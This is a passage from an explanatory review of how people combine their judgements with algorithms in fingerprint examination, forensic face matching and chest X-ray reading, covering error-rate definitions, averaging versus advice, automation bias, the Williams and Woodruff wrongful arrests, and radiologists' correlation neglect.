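The 0.1% figure that courts have relied on is the share of nonmated comparisons that ended in a false identification. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) incorrectly describes it as one error in every 1,000 identifications. The share of identifications that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs are mated, just as the share of false alarms among recalled women depends on how many have cancer. In the 2011 study, where most pairs were mated, 0.2% of identifications were wrong.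 In the 2025 study, which had four nonmated pairs for every mated one, a little over 1% were wrong.

### Inconclusive and no-value answers

A third of the responses to mated pairs in the 2025 study were "inconclusive" or "no value", which are neither right nor wrong in the usual sense. Error rates depend greatly on how researchers count these answers. Luby and Kadane (2025) recalculated the 2011 rates in several ways in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*. The table compares their results with rates calculated from the 2025 percentages above. Both sets of rates leave out no-value answers.

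| How inconclusive answers count | Nonmated, 2011 | Nonmated, 2025 | Mated, 2011 | Mated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 0.1% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Not at all | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| As errors | 21% | 16% | 55% | 26% |

Published error rates usually follow the first row, which keeps inconclusive answers in the total but never counts them as mistakes. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would therefore get a perfect score, though it may be the best answer for a badly smudged print. One participant in the 2011 study made no false exclusions, but identified only 16% of the mated pairs and excluded only 5% of the nonmated ones. Leaving out no-value answers has a similar effect, since an examiner who rejects difficult latents at the start has fewer chances to make a recorded error.

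Counting every inconclusive answer as an error goes too far the other way, because it penalises examiners for admitting that a print contains too little information. Luby and Kadane instead estimate how much of the variation comes from the examiners. They calculate how often each examiner answers "inconclusive" and how often each pair receives that answer, and then compare the two variances:

examiners' share = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between pairs)

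Suppose eight examiners judge four pairs, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. The examiners' share is 100% if two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, and zero if all eight give that answer for the same pair and no other. In the 2011 fingerprint data, the share was 6.5% on mated pairs and 15.5% on nonmated pairs. In a bullet-comparison study, it was 53% on pairs from the same gun. Counting only the examiners' share as failures would put the 2011 failure rate on mated pairs at around 10%, instead of 7.5% or 55%.

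The method detects disagreement among examiners, so it cannot detect a bias they all share. If every examiner were too cautious about the same prints, the formula would attribute their inconclusive answers to the prints. *'Inconclusives'* (Biedermann, 2026), a commentary on the paper, uses an examiner's share of inconclusive answers to describe how assertive that examiner is, which does not require labeling each answer right or wrong.

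Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) trace some disagreements between fingerprint examiners to the images and some to each examiner's implicit threshold for reaching a conclusion. Examiners also sometimes change their own decisions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

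### Pooling three or more examiners

Verification adds one opinion, but a laboratory could also let several examiners vote. Tangen, Kent and Searston tested this in a 2020 experiment with 36 professional examiners from four Australian police forces and 36 novices. Their *Correction* (2023) amended one figure from the experiment. Everyone judged the same 24 mated and 24 nonmated pairs. The researchers chose the nonmated exemplars by searching a national database of about 67 million prints for close look-alikes. Participants rated each pair from 1 (sure different) to 12 (sure same), with no inconclusive option.

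Participants had only 20 seconds per pair for 44 of the 48 pairs. Experts and novices both recognised 71% of the mated pairs, but experts falsely identified 8.5% of the nonmated pairs and novices 50%. The experts' advantage in this test was therefore in rejecting look-alikes. The researchers then drew random groups from the recorded answers and applied three rules, following either the majority, the most confident member or the member with the most years of experience. All three rules improved on individual experts. The majority rule did best and seniority worst, and the benefit of adding experts levelled off at about nine. Majority voting cut the experts' false-negative rate by up to 12 percentage points and their false-positive rate by up to 8, but the novices' false-positive rate stayed near 50%.

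With unlimited time, trios deciding by majority vote had these results:

| | Mated pairs correctly identified | Nonmated pairs falsely identified |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 85% | 2.8% |
| Trios of experts | 96% | 0% |
| Individual novices | 76% | 60% |
| Trios of novices | 79% | 71% |

Voting made the novices worse on nonmated pairs because individual novices were wrong more than half the time, as Condorcet's theorem would predict. The experts' 0% false identification rate after voting is uncertain because it comes from only 24 group decisions. Each participant judged only four pairs without a time limit, so each pair received three untimed expert judgements, enough for one trio. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be no false identifications in 24 decisions about 8% of the time. The individual experts' rate of 2.8% represents only two errors in 72 judgements.

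The experiment supports pooling examiners' decisions, but it does not show how often a trio would err in casework. In casework, examiners can take their time and answer "inconclusive", and they usually work through a list of candidates instead of judging one pair at a time.

### The order of the candidate list

An examiner who sees a ranked list knows which candidate the software ranked as most similar. Dror and Wertheim tested whether knowing this influenced 23 qualified examiners. The examiners believed they were doing routine casework, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual.

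*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports results from 3,680 lists containing 55,200 comparisons. The researchers used 160 latent prints of medium or low quality and generated lists of 10 or 20 candidates for them. Most lists contained no match, as in ordinary searches. In the others, the matching print was at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and different examiners received the same latent with its match in different places. In further experiments, the researchers changed the similarity scores alone or both the scores and the order.

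The matching print's position in the candidate list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. Changing its score had no such effect. Different examiners saw the same latent with the same matching print in different positions, so the prints cannot easily explain the effect of position.

Examiners also made more false identifications near the top of the list, sometimes when the correct match was further down. This could be automation bias, but the wrong candidates near the top may also have been most similar to the latent print, and that similarity alone could have misled the examiners.

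Laboratories can shuffle the candidates and remove their ranks, so that a candidate's position gives examiners no information. Shuffling slows the work, because the match is usually the top candidate when a search succeeds. In a shuffled list of ten, an examiner would have to check 5.5 candidates on average to reach the match. Hiding the scores would be easier but probably less useful, because they had little influence on examiners in the experiment.

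Blind verification is another safeguard. Ulery and colleagues point out that a verifier who receives only identifications can guess what the first examiner decided, so laboratories should mix in exclusions and inconclusive comparisons. Rechecking these would also catch some true matches that the first examiner dismissed. It would not help if both examiners worked from the same ranked list and gave the lower candidates too little attention.

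### Resistance to statistical tools

Examiners already depend on software to choose candidate prints, but many oppose using it to judge whether two prints match. Researchers have developed statistical tools that assess the strength of a match. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) describes practitioners' reactions to these tools as ranging from passive scepticism to outright opposition.

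Some objections are practical. Opponents point to cases where algorithms have failed and worry that laboratories will adopt new tools without enough training, oversight or quality control. Using these tools can lead to someone's imprisonment, and they have to withstand challenges in court. Like the clinicians who objected to Meehl's statistical rules, opponents also argue that an algorithm may ignore unusual circumstances or information that is hard to express as numbers, and that relying on it for important decisions may be unethical. Some practitioners may also want to protect their professional autonomy.

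Swofford and Champod don't regard this resistance as merely irrational, but they note that people often judge algorithms more strictly than they judge other people. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Later work by Logg and colleagues suggests that people aren't always averse to algorithms, particularly when they haven't yet seen how accurate the algorithm is.

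The long record of statistical rules outperforming clinicians is a good reason to test such tools on fingerprints, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is better than a trained examiner. Examiners falsely identify only about one nonmated pair in 500 to 1,000, so researchers would need many thousands of comparisons to show that a tool lowers that rate. They could more easily show that a tool reduces false exclusions or makes examiners more consistent about when to answer "inconclusive".

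Medicine went through a similar dispute in the 1990s. Gordon Guyatt, a leader of the movement to base treatment on research evidence, first called it "scientific medicine", and colleagues resented the implication that their work was unscientific. The name "evidence-based medicine" was easier to accept, and over the next two decades the approach became standard.

Swofford and Champod think that fear of an all-or-nothing choice between examiner and algorithm has made the dispute worse. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had encouraged that fear by suggesting methods that leave examiners "little or no judgment". Swofford and Champod instead propose six levels of use. At Level 0, the examiner works without an algorithm. At Levels 1 and 2, she reaches her own conclusion before using the algorithm as a check. Her first judgement is therefore independent of the algorithm's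 assessment of the match, so a disagreement can reveal an error by either one. From Level 3 upwards, the algorithm provides the main basis for the conclusion, and at Level 5 it has complete control.

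## Face identification by averaging and by advice

Face examiners judge whether two images, such as a passport photograph and a frame from a security camera, show the same person. This is surprisingly hard when the face is unfamiliar, though easy when it is familiar. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the usual error rate at 10–20% of pairs with good photographs, and above 30% when the pictures vary as much as they do in practice. Doing the job every day does not guarantee improvement. In one test, passport officers were as accurate on average as untrained people, and individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct.

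A face recognition algorithm converts each of two photographs into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512 of them, and calculates how similar the lists are. It answers "same" if the similarity score passes a threshold and "different" if it doesn't. Airport gates refer travellers to an officer when the answer is "different". An agency can combine the algorithm's judgement with a person's by averaging its score with the person's rating, or by showing her its answer and letting her decide. Researchers have tested both methods on closely related sets of photographs. Averaging was often more accurate than the algorithm alone, but people who saw the algorithm's answers were usually less accurate than the algorithm.

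### Averaging an examiner with an algorithm

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people on 20 pairs of photographs. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. The researchers had picked pairs that were hard for earlier participants and older algorithms.

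| Group | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Examiners make slow, detailed comparisons that may be used in court, and reviewers make quicker ones that can give police a lead. Super-recognisers are people with exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The students judged the pairs of faces in one sitting, but everyone else had three months. The examiners and reviewers also used their laboratories' normal tools. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Individual accuracy varied widely. At least one examiner scored below the median student, while at least one fingerprint examiner, with no training in faces, made no errors.

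The researchers also tested four algorithms, dating from 2015 to 2017, on the same pairs. The oldest matched the median student, with an AUC of 0.68, and the best reached 0.96, slightly above the median examiner. The researchers rescaled each algorithm's scores to the seven-point scale and averaged them with each person's rating for each pair of photographs. Examiners averaged with the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0, and their accuracy varied less than that of examiners working alone. This combination also beat the average of two examiners. Without an algorithm, reaching a median of 1.0 required averaging the ratings of four examiners.

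The weaker algorithms provide the more interesting evidence that people and machines make different mistakes. The 2016 algorithm had an AUC of only 0.76, yet averaging its judgments with an examiner's worked as well as adding a second examiner, whose own AUC would typically be 0.93. An algorithm that weak is unlikely to help so much unless it often misjudges different pairs of faces from the examiner. Adding a second 2017 algorithm to an examiner and the best algorithm brought no further gain, but the median AUC was already 1.0, which left little room for improvement.

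Twenty pairs are very few for distinguishing such high scores. The AUC compares each of the 12 same-person pairs with each of the 8 different-person pairs, which makes only 96 comparisons. The best algorithm got 92 of them right, and a single badly scored pair of photographs could account for all four errors. A median of 1.0 means that for at least 29 of the 57 examiners, averaging their ratings with the algorithm's ranked all 12 same-person pairs above all 8 others. These combinations might well have made errors on a longer test.

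Confident mistakes are the most dangerous in court, and examiners rarely made them. When two faces belonged to different people, examiners gave the strongest "same person" rating 0.9% of the time, or in about four of 456 judgements. Averaging their ratings with those of the best algorithm reduced confident errors further.

### Who should be averaged in

In 2025, Phillips and colleagues examined when averaging a person's judgement with an algorithm's helps and when it does harm. They reanalysed the judgements of 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had viewed 84 pairs of photographs for 30 seconds each and rated them from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). The algorithm was the same 2015 network that had scored 0.68 on the 20 pairs in the earlier study. Its AUC on these 84 pairs was 0.947, so an algorithm's score depends heavily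 on which photographs it compares.

The network's raw output is a distance between two lists of numbers, on a scale of its own. The researchers converted it to the human scale with this formula:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the distance for one pair, s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest distances in the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. If the distances run from 20 to 100, a distance of 40 lies a quarter of the way up and becomes 2 on the five-point scale. Averaging this with a person's rating of 5 gives 3.5. The smallest and largest distances affect every other score. If one unusual pair raised the largest distance to 180, the distance of 40 would become 1.5. A laboratory that handles one case at a time would therefore have to fix both ends of the range in advance.

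The researchers measured the benefit of averaging against the better of the two partners:

fusion benefit = AUC of the average − AUC of the better partner

A positive value means complementarity. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between person and machine widened (correlation −0.90), as it did for pairs of people (−0.74). The proximal accuracy rule, which also describes doctors who pool their diagnoses, therefore held when one partner was a machine.

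Averaging a person's judgments with the machine's generally helped even when the person was less accurate, as long as their AUC was no more than 0.092 below the machine's, which here meant at least 0.855. The researchers call this range the critical fusion zone. For most people below it, averaging gave a less accurate result than the machine alone. The researchers therefore tried a selective rule, which averages the two if the gap is 0.092 or less and otherwise uses only the machine's answer. This is a form of deferral that depends on who is judging rather than on the case.

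| | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Selective rule | 0.969 | 0.947 |

When everyone was averaged with the machine, about a quarter of the combinations scored lower than the machine alone. The selective rule necessarily removed these low-scoring combinations, because it replaced the weakest people with the machine.

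The extra 0.007 in the mean is less convincing. The researchers chose the limit of 0.092 because it gave the highest mean AUC of those they tried, then reported the rule's performance on the same people and photographs. A limit chosen this way partly fits chance patterns in the data, so the rule would probably do a little worse on new cases. The rule also used each person's AUC on the very pairs in question, which a laboratory could only estimate from an earlier test.

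The limit transferred poorly to a second dataset, the 184 people and 20 pairs from 2018. With the best 2017 algorithm, it was 0.188, about twice as wide. Averaging everyone with that algorithm gave a mean AUC of 0.944, below the algorithm's own 0.958, because many of the students and fingerprint examiners were far less accurate than it was. The selective rule reached 0.975. Both tests support leaving out people who are much less accurate than the algorithm, but an agency would have to set its own limit on one batch of cases and check it on another.

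The 2025 study also paired people with each other. With the best possible set of partners, the mean AUC on the 84 pairs was 0.973, against 0.946 with random partners. In breast screening, matching readers gained far less over random pairing. In the 2025 study, skill ranged from students to professional examiners, and the researchers chose the best partners by how well each pair had already done on the test.

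Face recognition algorithms have improved a great deal since these studies. In tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), many of the leading systems now exceed 99.9% accuracy on high-quality photographs, though this figure is not directly comparable with scores on pairs chosen to be difficult. But Carragher and Hancock ran a newer network on a 168-pair version of the test used to set the 0.092 limit, and it classified every pair correctly. Its AUC on that test is therefore 1.0, which averaging with a partner cannot improve. An agency that kept the old limit would still average in anyone who scored 0.908 or better, which could not raise accuracy and might lower it. People may still help with blurred or badly lit images, which remain hard even for the best systems.

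### Showing people the computer's answer

Carragher and Hancock used the same test to study advice. They recruited members of the UK public online. Each participant judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer, "same" or "different", shown below the photographs. The researchers told participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

Since the real network made no mistakes, the researchers simulated imperfect systems by reversing some of its answers. In most of the experiments they reversed the ones closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to slip. Over five experiments, the simulated systems ranged from 54.8% to 97.6% accurate:

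| What differed | System alone | People alone | People with its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stated | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Similarity score added | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
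| Accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate system helped people, but each would have done better alone than the people using it did. Participants who received no answers in the second half did not improve, so practice does not explain the gains.

Most of the loss came from participants relying too little on the system's answers. The 97.6%-accurate system was right on 82 of 84 pairs. Participants who saw its answers were right on about 70, so on average they overruled at least 12 correct answers, although the researchers had told them the system's exact accuracy.

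Participants also showed automation bias. On the few pairs where the 97.6% accurate system was wrong, seeing its answer lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points when both photographs showed the same person and by 15 points when they showed different people. A border officer checking for the system's mistakes would thus have been slightly worse at catching them after seeing its answer.

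The fifth experiment gave people the best chance of beating the system. One version of the 90.5% system made its eight errors on pairs that at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. Anyone who accepted its 76 correct answers and judged the other eight pairs as accurately as unaided people had would have scored above 99%, but participants averaged 82.9%. The system's wrong answers made people less accurate even on these easy pairs, though the drop was larger on hard ones.

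The 54.8% system did not measurably harm participants' performance, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They presumably noticed its repeated mistakes. People can apparently judge roughly how accurate a system is overall, but they have little idea whether it is right about a particular pair.

### What a label does to judgement

A "same" or "different" label might make people look less carefully at the faces, or it might make them more willing to give one of the two answers. To distinguish these effects, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) analysed ratings of 12 pairs of faces by 343 volunteers. A control group saw no labels. The others saw a label with each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. The labels carried no information, because for each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same" and the rest saw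 "different".

| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% |

Researchers summarise how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of zero means guessing. d′ was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels changed the threshold instead, so volunteers who read "same" needed less resemblance before they agreed. The effect was equally large whether the labels supposedly came from other people or from a computer, although 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications and only 8% said they distrusted a computer's.

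A lower threshold does the most harm where impostors are rare, as they are at a border. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) built a test of 160 pairs with only 16 mismatches, using faces that reflected London's ethnic mix. Participants rated each pair unaided, then again after seeing the output of a real network. The network had made no errors on these faces, and participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar ones. None of the 110 participants got a perfect score, though copying the network would have earned one.

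Half of them saw the network's yes-or-no answer and half saw its similarity score. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but those who saw only yes-or-no answers soon became more inclined to say "same", even in the ratings they gave before seeing the network's answer for that pair. Nine in ten of the answers they saw were "same", and nothing showed which were close calls. Their confidence also shifted about as much on close calls as on clear ones after they saw the network's answer, while those who saw scores changed their ratings less when the score was near the threshold. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing border staff the score.

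The case for showing similarity scores rests more on bias and confidence than on accuracy. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, adding a similarity score made no significant difference. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found a marginal improvement when they showed a similarity rating next to the yes-or-no answer. The rating also made people more certain, but did not help them reject the network's wrong answers.

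Kokje and colleagues used a publicly available network that made real errors, on about 7% of pairs. In their first experiment, 94 participants saw its answers described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy, though its true accuracy was always the same. People did best when they were given no figure, but the differences were too small to be reliable. They did 19.3% better on pairs the network got right than on pairs it got wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the pairs a network gets wrong are also hard for people. Carragher and Hancock provide firmer evidence on the effect of wrong answers, because they compared the same pairs with and without a wrong answer.

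A second experiment, with 78 participants, varied how common mismatches were. Overall accuracy did not change significantly when mismatches fell from 50% of pairs to 10% or 5%, but people again leaned towards "same" when mismatches were rare. The experiment was a weak test of how well people detect impostors, since the 10% block contained only four mismatches and the 5% block only two.

On average, the participants did not beat the network in any of the three experiments, though some individuals did. In the first experiment, 40 of the 94 exceeded its accuracy when they were given its answers without an accuracy figure. But 30 of them exceeded it in the block without advice, so skill, or luck over 48 pairs, probably explains most of those high scores better than good use of the network's advice does.

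Evidence is mixed on whether people who trust automation more benefit more from its advice. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which they did. Mueller and colleagues found no such relationship, but they asked about trust in AI in general, and only after the task. When a system is nearly always right, people who copy it more often will score higher, so a link between trust and improvement doesn't show that trusting people can tell good answers from bad. People also find it hard to ignore an answer once they have seen it. In an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, also described by Kokje and colleagues, correct labels made people more accurate even when they were told to disregard the labels.

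### Why averaging did better

An average gives the machine's score a fixed weight, so a person cannot discard a correct answer because she disagrees with it. Her rating can still tip a close case, but it does not overturn one in which the machine's score is far from the threshold. She also gives her rating before she sees the machine's answer, so the machine's mistakes cannot influence her. When she receives the machine's answer as advice, she has to decide how much weight to give it for every pair, and the participants in these experiments gave too little weight to an accurate machine.

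Carragher and Hancock's first experiment allows a rough estimate of the cost. Their participants had a d′ of 1.67 alone and 2.34 with advice, and the system had 3.96. If two sets of ratings are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of r, the d′ of their average is:

d′ of the average = (d′ of person + d′ of machine) / √(2(1 + r))

Averaging gives 3.98 if the errors are unrelated, about the same as the system alone, and 3.25 if their correlation is 0.5. Both are well above the 2.34 that participants reached with advice. The calculation is hypothetical, since the system in that experiment gave only yes-or-no answers, but it suggests that averaging would have lost much less of the system's accuracy than advice did.

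It also suggests that averaging would have had little chance of beating this system by a useful margin, because the participants were much less accurate. The examiners in 2018 had an AUC of 0.93 and their best algorithm 0.96, a gap close to ideal for averaging under the proximal accuracy rule. Part of the contrast between the two lines of research therefore comes from who took part. The professionals had career experience, their own tools and three months to finish, while the online volunteers were paid £2.50 and finished in about 18 minutes.

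The machines in the averaging studies made real errors, while most of the advice experiments used simulated errors or a network that made none. Real systems may make errors on the same pairs that people do. Carragher and Hancock found that when two images showed the same person, pairs that people often misjudged also tended to get lower similarity scores from the network, with a correlation of 0.56 between human accuracy and the score. The relationship was weaker for pairs of different people. A person checking a real system may therefore be least reliable on the pairs where it needs checking.

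The averaging studies and the advice experiments also measured accuracy differently. The averaging studies used the AUC, which doesn't depend on where people set their threshold. The advice experiments counted right and wrong answers, or used measures based on those counts, which do depend on it. An agency that averages ratings still has to choose a threshold before it can admit anyone, and a badly chosen one would make its decisions less accurate than a high AUC suggests.

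Carragher and Hancock suggest testing averaging as a remedy, with more weight given to the person or the system, whichever has the better record. They add that the person would still need a way to report absurd mistakes. If a system matched a traveller to a photograph of someone obviously different, a fixed average might let the match stand, even though an officer looking at both faces would see that it was wrong. Howard and colleagues think averaging suits forensic laboratories, where an examiner can finish her comparison before a third party combines her result with the algorithm's. Border officers, by contrast, have only seconds for each traveller.

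### Candidate lists and wrongful arrests

Police often have a photograph of an unknown person but no suspect. They search a database for similar faces, and someone then compares the candidates with the photograph, as a fingerprint examiner does with prints after an AFIS search. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 experiment by White and colleagues in which a commercial system searched millions of photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to each target. Participants found the right person in only 45% of the lists that included them. When the right person was absent, participants picked a wrong face 55% of the time. Passport officers who used such software daily made errors on more than half of the lists, as did students. In a later study by Heyer and colleagues, novices and professional reviewers both made more errors on longer lists.

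Wrong choices from such searches have led to arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches that he did not commit, an early case that Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that June. An examiner at the Michigan State Police had run a search on a blurred still from the shop's security video and passed on Williams's old driving licence photograph as a lead. The accompanying report included a warning that the match was not grounds for arrest. Detectives then showed the photograph in a line-up of six to a security contractor for the shop, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a search returned an old police photograph of her and the victim picked her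 from a line-up.

People reviewed the match in both cases, and their reviews made the evidence look stronger. A line-up built around a search result is a poor check on it, because the software has already found someone who resembles the person in the video. A witness who remembers that person's face may well pick the same look-alike. The contractor in the Williams case was even less independent, since she compared his photograph with the same video the software had used for its search.

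Cases like these become known when the accused can show that the police have the wrong person, so we can't use a count of them to estimate how often searches lead to wrongful arrests. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold such a line-up, they need independent evidence that links the person to the crime.

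## Radiologists given a classifier's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first circulated in July 2023, latest version 12 August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but a classifier's predictions did not, even though the classifier was more accurate than most of them. Radiologists should be better placed to improve on a computer's answers than the volunteers who matched faces, who had no special training and saw only the photographs that the computer had compared. Radiologists are specialists, and they often know things about a patient that a classifier doesn't, such as whether she has a cough.

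### The experiment

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. They read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system under four conditions: with no other information, with the patient's history, with the classifier's predictions, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The classifier, CheXpert, was an academic system from 2019 trained on 224,316 X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities with a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

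Each of 159 radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays once, 15 patients under each of the four conditions. The 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the predictions and then with them. The answers from these last two groups show how each radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed between conditions.

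The radiologists probably didn't get this result because they were unfamiliar with the classifier. Before they started, they learned how it worked and how its performance had compared with that of other radiologists, looked at 50 example predictions and passed a comprehension test. They were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

The reference standard came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The classifier was at a slight disadvantage because, unlike the specialists, it never saw the history. The main results held under several other definitions of the reference standard, including one that left out cases the specialists were unsure about.

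The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (fluid, pus or another substance replacing air in part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The classifier had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the classifier's had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities contained useful information that the classifier's did not.

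Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the classifier's but did not significantly change their average error. Seeing the history reduced that error by 4%. The predictions made readings about 4% slower.

Radiologists' average accuracy did not change because gains on some cases offset losses on others. They became more accurate when the classifier was nearly certain that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure, and got worse on those where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who used the predictions correctly would never lose accuracy on average by seeing them, because she could ignore any uninformative prediction.

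### How to update on a prediction

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 60% probability that the patient has it, then sees that the classifier's estimate is 30%. Bayes' rule determines how she should combine the two estimates. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent.

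1. Her own 60% corresponds to odds of 60/40, or 1.5.
2. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds are 10/90, or 0.11. The classifier's 30% corresponds to 30/70, or 0.43, so the image has multiplied its odds by about 3.9. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio. It means that a prediction of 30% is 3.9 times as common among patients with the finding as among patients without it.
3. If the classifier's evidence were independent of hers, she would multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio. The result is 1.5 × 3.9 = 5.8, or a probability of 85%.

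An independent prediction of 30% should raise her estimate from 60%, even though 30% is lower. It is three times the usual rate, so it would be further evidence that the finding is present.

She and the classifier have looked at the same X-ray, so the shadow that led her to 60% probably also raised the classifier's prediction, and multiplying by 3.9 would count it twice. Among patients she would rate at 60%, she needs to know how often the classifier predicts 30% for those with the finding and for those without it. Suppose that 60 of 100 such patients have the finding, and that the classifier gives about 30% to 12 of those 60 and to 16 of the other 40. The likelihood ratio is then 20%/40%, or 0.5, and her odds should fall from 1.5 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. This matches the patient counts, since 12 of the 28 patients with this prediction have the finding. A prediction of 30% is high for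 an average patient but low for one whose X-ray looks this suspicious, so it should make her less confident that the finding is present.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists who had read the same patients with and without predictions to estimate how they actually combined the two. Their model, written in odds, is:

final odds = (likelihood ratio)^b × (own odds)^d

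Here b is the weight on the classifier's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own. A radiologist who followed Bayes' rule would have b and d equal to 1, and would use the likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap between the two sources of evidence. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with the likelihood ratio that ignores the overlap. The radiologists therefore gave the prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, an error known as correlation neglect.

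In the example, the model gives odds of 3.9^0.26 × 1.5^0.88, or about 2.0, which is a probability of 67%. The radiologist should have lowered her estimate from 60% to 43%, but she raises it. Underweighting the prediction would not have caused this on its own. If she had used the correct likelihood ratio of 0.5 with a weight of 0.26, and given her own reading full weight, she would have lowered her estimate, though only to 56%.

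The real data show the same pattern. When the classifier's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how an update that ignores the overlap would compare with the correct one:

| Update that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing the prediction |
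|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than the correct update | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but larger | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

The errors are on a scale of 0 to 100. The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, which is why the predictions made so little difference on average.

The researchers had not planned this model before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the four conditions. They did test other explanations. Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the classifier was confident that a finding was absent, which doesn't fit the explanation that they raise probabilities readily but are reluctant to lower them because they could be sued for missing something.

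### When overlap makes help harmful

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when correlation neglect does more harm than the classifier's information does good. They split the effect of assistance into two parts:

benefit of assistance = value of the classifier's new information − cost of misusing it

One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a classifier each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If their errors are unrelated, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if they flag the same people, because both react to the same shadow, the probability remains 6.5%. A doctor who overlooked this would believe that patients flagged by both were very probably ill, and might treat many healthy people.

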